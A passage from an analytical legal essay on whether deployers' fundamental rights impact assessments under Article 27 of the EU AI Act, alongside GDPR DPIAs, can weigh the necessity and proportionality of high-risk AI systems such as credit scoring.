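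The FRIA should reveal part of the problem. Under Article 27(1)(d), the lender must identify the specific risks of harm to women, and it cannot meet this duty by referring to a DPIA that does not mention them. But it can report the higher refusal rate without comparing the two versions. The lender would then have justified the income records in the DPIA and disclosed the disadvantage to women in the FRIA without considering whether that disadvantage was justified.

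Putting both assessments in one document would not necessarily help. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, written for organisations that need both, begins with a yes-or-no question about whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. It covers necessity and proportionality in detail in the DPIA part, which is about forty pages long. The FRIA part is five pages long and contains a scoping questionnaire and matrices for factors such as the probability and gravity of harm. A lender could complete both parts without comparing its reasons for using the data with the effect on women.

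### "Rights and freedoms" under the GDPR

One can object that the lender simply wrote a bad DPIA. Article 35 of the GDPR refers to risks to "rights and freedoms", not just to privacy. Pandit and Rintamäki call this phrase "all-encompassing" and conclude that a DPIA covers a broader range of rights than a FRIA, which is limited to fundamental rights. Recital 75 also lists discrimination first among the possible harms. Scoring an applicant is itself processing of personal data, so an assessment of whether the scoring is proportionate could include its effect on women.

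This objection is right about the risks, since a DPIA for a scoring system should examine discrimination and the lender's did not. It is less convincing about the balancing. Under Article 35(7)(b), the controller assesses the processing against its purposes, and it can comply with those words by showing that it needs the data. The risks to people's rights come under point (c), which, like Article 27(1)(d), does not expressly require the controller to justify the remaining risks. Pandit and Rintamäki's definition of proportionality, taken from the EDPS, refers to a "logical link" between a measure and its objective, which is closer to suitability than to balancing.

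The GDPR also protects only people whose data the controller processes. If a city refuses a parent's benefit on the basis of an AI score, the children may go without necessities, whether or not the city processed their data. The FRIA must cover them if the decision is likely to affect them.

DPIAs may be narrower in practice than in law. ECNL states that in practice they do not comprehensively cover fundamental rights. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because data protection officers often lead DPIAs and know more about retention periods than about indirect discrimination.

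### Pending changes and guidelines

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, separately from the proposal that amended the AI Act. The changes to Article 35 would introduce EU-wide lists of processing that does or does not require a DPIA, and a common template and method. Controllers now depend partly on national lists. Pandit and Rintamäki report 94 different conditions for a DPIA across the GDPR, the EDPB's guidelines and 30 such lists. The proposal would not change the necessity and proportionality test in Article 35(7)(b).

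A proposed change to the definition of personal data could matter more. ECNL warns that companies might claim their data is not personal because they cannot link it to an individual themselves. If the claim succeeded, the GDPR would not apply to them and they would not need a DPIA, the only assessment that expressly requires deployers to consider necessity. They might still have to carry out a FRIA.

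These changes were apparently still pending in the autumn of 2026. In May, ECNL described the proposal as under negotiation. In *EU AI Act*, an overview updated on 28 October, Fazlioglu (2026) still expected further changes to both laws.

The Commission and the EDPB are also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. In March, a Commission official said the two bodies would not wait for the legislative changes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). By early December 2026, they had apparently not published a draft.

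At a conference described in Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė indicated that the guidelines may allow organisations to cover the DPIA and the FRIA in one document. The guidelines should also recognise that DPIAs are more general, while FRIAs concern specific cases. A bank that has written one DPIA for all its lending may therefore find little in it to refer to when assessing a particular scoring system for a particular group of customers.

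## Can a deployer's assessment do the balancing?

A deployer can add a proportionality test to its FRIA, but it needs a way to weigh one right against another. Legal scholars and public authorities have proposed methods that differ mainly in when the weighing takes place. Some rate the risk to each right and leave the balancing until afterwards, while others try to settle in advance which right prevails. The Dutch government's questionnaire simply asks officials whether the benefits justify the interference.

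### Rating each right separately

Mantelero (2024) proposes in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that deployers rate the likelihood and severity of harm for each right. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, meaning how many of the people concerned it could reach. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. Each rating is low, medium, high or very high.

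The lender whose system refused 18% of women and 12% of otherwise similar men could rate the risk of discrimination as follows. The second column covers the version that ignores earnings gaps caused by parental leave and refuses 13% of women.

| | Current system | Changed system | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high | Medium | The gap in refusals falls from six points to one |
| Exposure | Low | Low | Most women get a loan under either version |
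| Gravity | High | High | An applicant may lose the home she wanted to buy |
| Effort to reverse | Medium | Medium | She can apply elsewhere, but loses time |

The lender combines the first two ratings into a likelihood and the last two into a severity, then combines these into one level of risk. Suppose this gives a high risk for the current system and a medium risk for the changed one. The lender must also rate the risk to data protection, which is slightly higher under the changed system because the lender has to ask applicants why their earnings stopped. Mantelero does not average across rights, so the lender cannot offset one result against the other.

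The lender cannot tell from the ratings which version to choose. The ratings also leave out the 19 extra defaults the change would cause, because a default is a cost to the lender and not a harm to an applicant's rights. Mantelero treats balancing as an "external factor" that comes in after the rating. The advantage of this order is that a lender cannot call a harm small just because the system is profitable. But a lender could also stop after the ratings and believe it has finished.

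Mantelero used the same approach in the ethics note of May 2026 for researchers seeking EU funding. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note keeps the four levels, avoids numerical scores and gives examples from 35 articles of the Charter. The note is not official EU guidance. It is also written for researchers whose proposals go to an ethics panel, which can ask for an assessment if there is none. Deployers do not face this review.

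The Catalan Data Protection Authority, APDCAT, promotes a FRIA model developed by a working group led by Mantelero, and says the group tested it in five real cases. In October 2026 the authority turned the model into free software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the user selects the affected rights, gives each one four ratings, enters measures against the risks and receives a recalculated "residual risk". The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. A residual risk of "medium" doesn't show whether the system's benefits justify that risk, although it could easily be mistaken for a verdict.

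### Deciding in advance which right prevails

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) makes proportionality analysis part of the assessment. It starts from definitional balancing, a method constitutional courts use. The court decides the dispute before it, as in case-by-case balancing, but also states a rule about when the same solution will apply in future. For credit scoring, such a rule might be that equal treatment of women and men prevails over a small gain in accuracy.

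They combine this with defeasible reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. Their main illustration is facial recognition in public places. Privacy prevails at first, but public safety can defeat it if the system helps reduce crime, no less intrusive alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the risks. Evidence that the system targets minorities can then defeat the argument from safety, and the authority must adjust the system or stop using it. This goes further than Article 27, which requires a deployer to update outdated information but not to reconsider its decision.

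The framework is less convincing on how to rank the rights. In another example, during a lethal pandemic, a provider trains an AI system on clinical data without the patients' consent. Ferrigno and colleagues rank privacy above public health. Because the system harms privacy, their reasoning rule adopts the next right on the list, public health. The harm itself triggers this choice, and the rule has no step to check whether anonymised data would have been enough. Someone would have to do the proportionality analysis earlier, when drawing up the ranking, and the example does not include it.

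Ferrigno and colleagues present the framework as conceptual and leave the formal model and algorithms to later work. They also describe Article 27 partly as Parliament proposed it, including a six-week consultation that is not in the adopted article.

A deployer has less authority to make such rules than a constitutional court. If a bank decides that accuracy outweighs equal treatment up to some limit, the rule binds nobody else, and the bank has chosen a limit that suits itself. Definitional balancing would work better if regulators set the rules for common uses such as credit scoring and deployers checked whether their own case was an exception.

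### The Dutch questionnaire

Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch Interior Ministry in 2021. Its part on fundamental rights follows the proportionality test closely. Officials identify the right and any specific legislation, judge how seriously the algorithm interferes with the right, and state their aims. They then assess whether the algorithm is suitable, whether it is necessary given the alternatives, and whether the aims are important enough to justify the interference. A city using FRAIA for its benefits software would have to explain why a simple rule was not good enough.

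*FRAIA* (Muis, 2024), a presentation by one of the Utrecht team, lists an informed decision about the algorithm's benefits and its impact on human rights among the intended results. Including benefits is the main difference from Article 27, because nobody can balance an interference against a benefit that the assessment leaves out.

Mantelero criticises the Dutch model, FRAIA, but his own method is compatible with it. His four ratings break down the vague idea of a serious interference, which a list of questions does not do. A deployer could use the ratings to answer FRAIA's question about seriousness and then go on to necessity and balancing.

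### Evidence from practice

Dutch government bodies applied FRAIA to 15 of their algorithms between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, and Straatman, Muis and colleagues collected the lessons in *FRAIA in action* (2024). The official summaries are favourable. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in action* (2024) reports that participants were "always positively surprised" by the process and its outcome. Digital Government's *FRAIA Useful Tool for Human Rights Conversation* (2024) is more restrained. It reports that FRAIA "often" left a positive impression despite earlier scepticism, and that participants valued the discussion between people with legal, ethical and technical backgrounds.

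The pilots were not independent. Utrecht University built the tool, and its Data School ran the sessions with Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government IT specialists. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article by Data School staff, discloses this and the Interior Ministry's funding of the sessions. The reactions suggest that officials can hold a useful discussion about balancing when experienced facilitators lead it. The reactions cannot show that the officials struck the right balance or would manage without help. A better test would be to give the same algorithm to two separate groups and compare their conclusions.

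The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) held interviews and focus groups in 2024 on high-risk AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The interviewees included providers, deployers and experts. FRA concludes that many people in the field do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights systematically.

The study is qualitative, so "many" cannot be turned into a percentage. The interviews took place around the time the EU adopted the AI Act, when no deployer yet had a duty under Article 27, and practice may have improved since. Even so, the finding matters for balancing, because an organisation that cannot work out how its system affects people has little basis for judging whether those effects are proportionate.

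*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, combines a questionnaire and a risk matrix into a method called FRIAct and tests it on a credit case, LoanLens. Seven of the ten authors work for the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the other three at universities. Bank staff know how lenders make decisions and what data they hold, which probably makes the method more practical. But a single test by the people who designed the method cannot show whether a bank would ever find against its own profitable system. To show that, a supervisor or consumer organisation would have to assess the same case independently.

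None of this evidence compares a deployer's balancing with a court's, which would be the most direct test.

### False precision

Scores can make a value judgement look like a measurement. Ferrigno and colleagues, for example, propose a formula for the "degree of right impact". A right's weight is the number of rights in the ranking divided by the right's position, so with two rights the first has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. The score is the total weight of the rights that prevail minus the total weight of the rights the system harms.

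In the pandemic example, public health prevails and counts 1, while privacy suffers and counts 2, so the score is 1 – 2 = –1. If public health had ranked first, the score would have been 2 – 1 = +1, with the same system and the same patients. The score is also the same whether the provider uses a hundred medical records or ten million, because it depends entirely on the ranking, which is itself the value judgement.

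Mantelero's method avoids the worst of this problem because it rates harms in words and never adds up the ratings for different rights. The ratings are still judgements, but a reader can see each one and dispute it. A women's organisation might accept that the lender harms few applicants but still argue that losing a home is very grave. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a single total score, but a much weaker reason to reject rating harms at all.

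### Deployers as judges in their own case

The deployer usually wants to use the system and may already have paid for it. It can influence the assessment's result by describing its aim broadly, comparing the system with a weak alternative or rating the harm as minor. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says a FRIA must inform the decision, not justify it afterwards. It also warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist.

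Public authorities routinely judge their own interferences with fundamental rights. A mayor who restricts a demonstration must weigh public order against freedom of assembly before any court reviews the decision. Somebody has to make the first judgement, and the deployer knows its own process and alternatives best. Treating the deployer's judgement as final would be dangerous.

The objection that deployers lack expertise is harder to answer. FRAIA relies on a group that includes lawyers, technical staff and the people who will use the algorithm. A ministry can assemble such a group, but a small municipality may have only one data protection officer and a vendor who offers to fill in the form. Shared assessments could help if each municipality still considers its own population and alternatives.

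### People without a say

Consultation matters for balancing because officials may misjudge how heavy a burden is, but Article 27 does not require it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), published by CECU, a Spanish federation of consumer organisations, criticises the article for its minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation in FRIAs.

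Rating rights one at a time can also hide who suffers most. Lasek-Markey and Hogan want FRIAs to consider intersectionality, meaning disadvantages from a combination of characteristics. For example, a system might treat women overall and migrants overall acceptably but still refuse migrant women far too often.

The Act gives affected people some rights. Deployers that use a high-risk system from Annex III to make or support decisions about people must tell those people. Under Article 85, anyone who believes someone has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 86 lets people obtain an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. Public authorities must register their use of such systems in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings, but the entries for policing and migration are not public.

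These rights help mainly once the system is running. The explanation covers the decision about one person, so it need not include the city's reasons for choosing the system or the alternatives the city considered. A deployer that wants to know how heavy the burden is will have to ask people before it starts using the system.

### Who would enforce the balance?

Articles 79 and 82 of the Act partly support Lasek-Markey and Hogan's prediction that market surveillance authorities will balance rights against each other. If an authority has reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system under Article 79. If the system complies with the Act but still presents such a risk, the authority must require the operator to act under Article 82. Deciding which risks are acceptable may well involve some balancing. However, these powers concern risks, and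 an authority could use them without asking whether a less intrusive method was available.

Lasek-Markey and Hogan's prediction is more plausible for a police system than for a credit score, because different authorities receive the FRIAs. Banks and insurers normally report to the financial supervisor, which probably knows less about indirect discrimination than about default rates. Police, migration authorities and courts generally report to the data protection authority, which has applied necessity tests for years.

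Under Article 77, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has breached fundamental rights law. An equality body could use the result under its own powers, for example to support a discrimination claim where national law allows this. The balancing would then take place under equality law, possibly before a court, rather than in the market surveillance authority's review of the FRIA.

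Lasek-Markey and Hogan's criticism of the penalties still holds in part. National law must now provide some sanction for skipping a FRIA, but the Act sets no fine for this, as Mantelero also notes. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching listed duties, including the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA.

The more serious weakness is in Article 99(8), which lets each Member State decide to what extent it will fine its public authorities. Most organisations that must carry out a FRIA are public bodies or work on their behalf. One country may fine a city that ignores Article 27, while another may only issue a warning.

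### A written record for others to review

The best reply to these objections is that the deployer's balance need not be final. If the deployer writes down its aim, the alternatives it tried and its reasons for accepting the burden on people's rights, an authority or court has a record to review.

Courts pay attention to such records. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice examined EU rules that required publishing the name of everyone who received certain farm subsidies and the amount they received. It declared the rules invalid for individuals, partly because nothing showed that the EU institutions had considered less intrusive forms of publication. A careful record can also help the party that restricts a right. In *Animal Defenders International* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld a British ban on political advertising on television and radio,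 and gave considerable weight to Parliament's thorough examination of the ban. Both cases concerned legislation, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a city that chose its software without looking at alternatives.

A record would also have helped the claimants in the SyRI case, because they could have disputed the figures in the State's own comparison of methods.

Records also let outsiders evaluate the balancing, which they could not do if it took place only in a meeting. The Dutch Interior Ministry, for example, asked the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners to examine completed FRAIAs to find out how government organisations fill them in and use them.

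A deployer can still write its reasons after it has made up its mind. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the dates of the FRIA and the purchase contract, and by asking whether the deployer tested the alternative or only mentioned it. Necessity is easier to review than balancing, because another expert can repeat a trial comparing two methods. A court may leave the deployer some room for judgement on the balance itself, but it can reject reasons that ignore an affected group or count a benefit nobody has measured.

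The reply works only if the deployer records these reasons and someone reads them. Article 27 guarantees neither.
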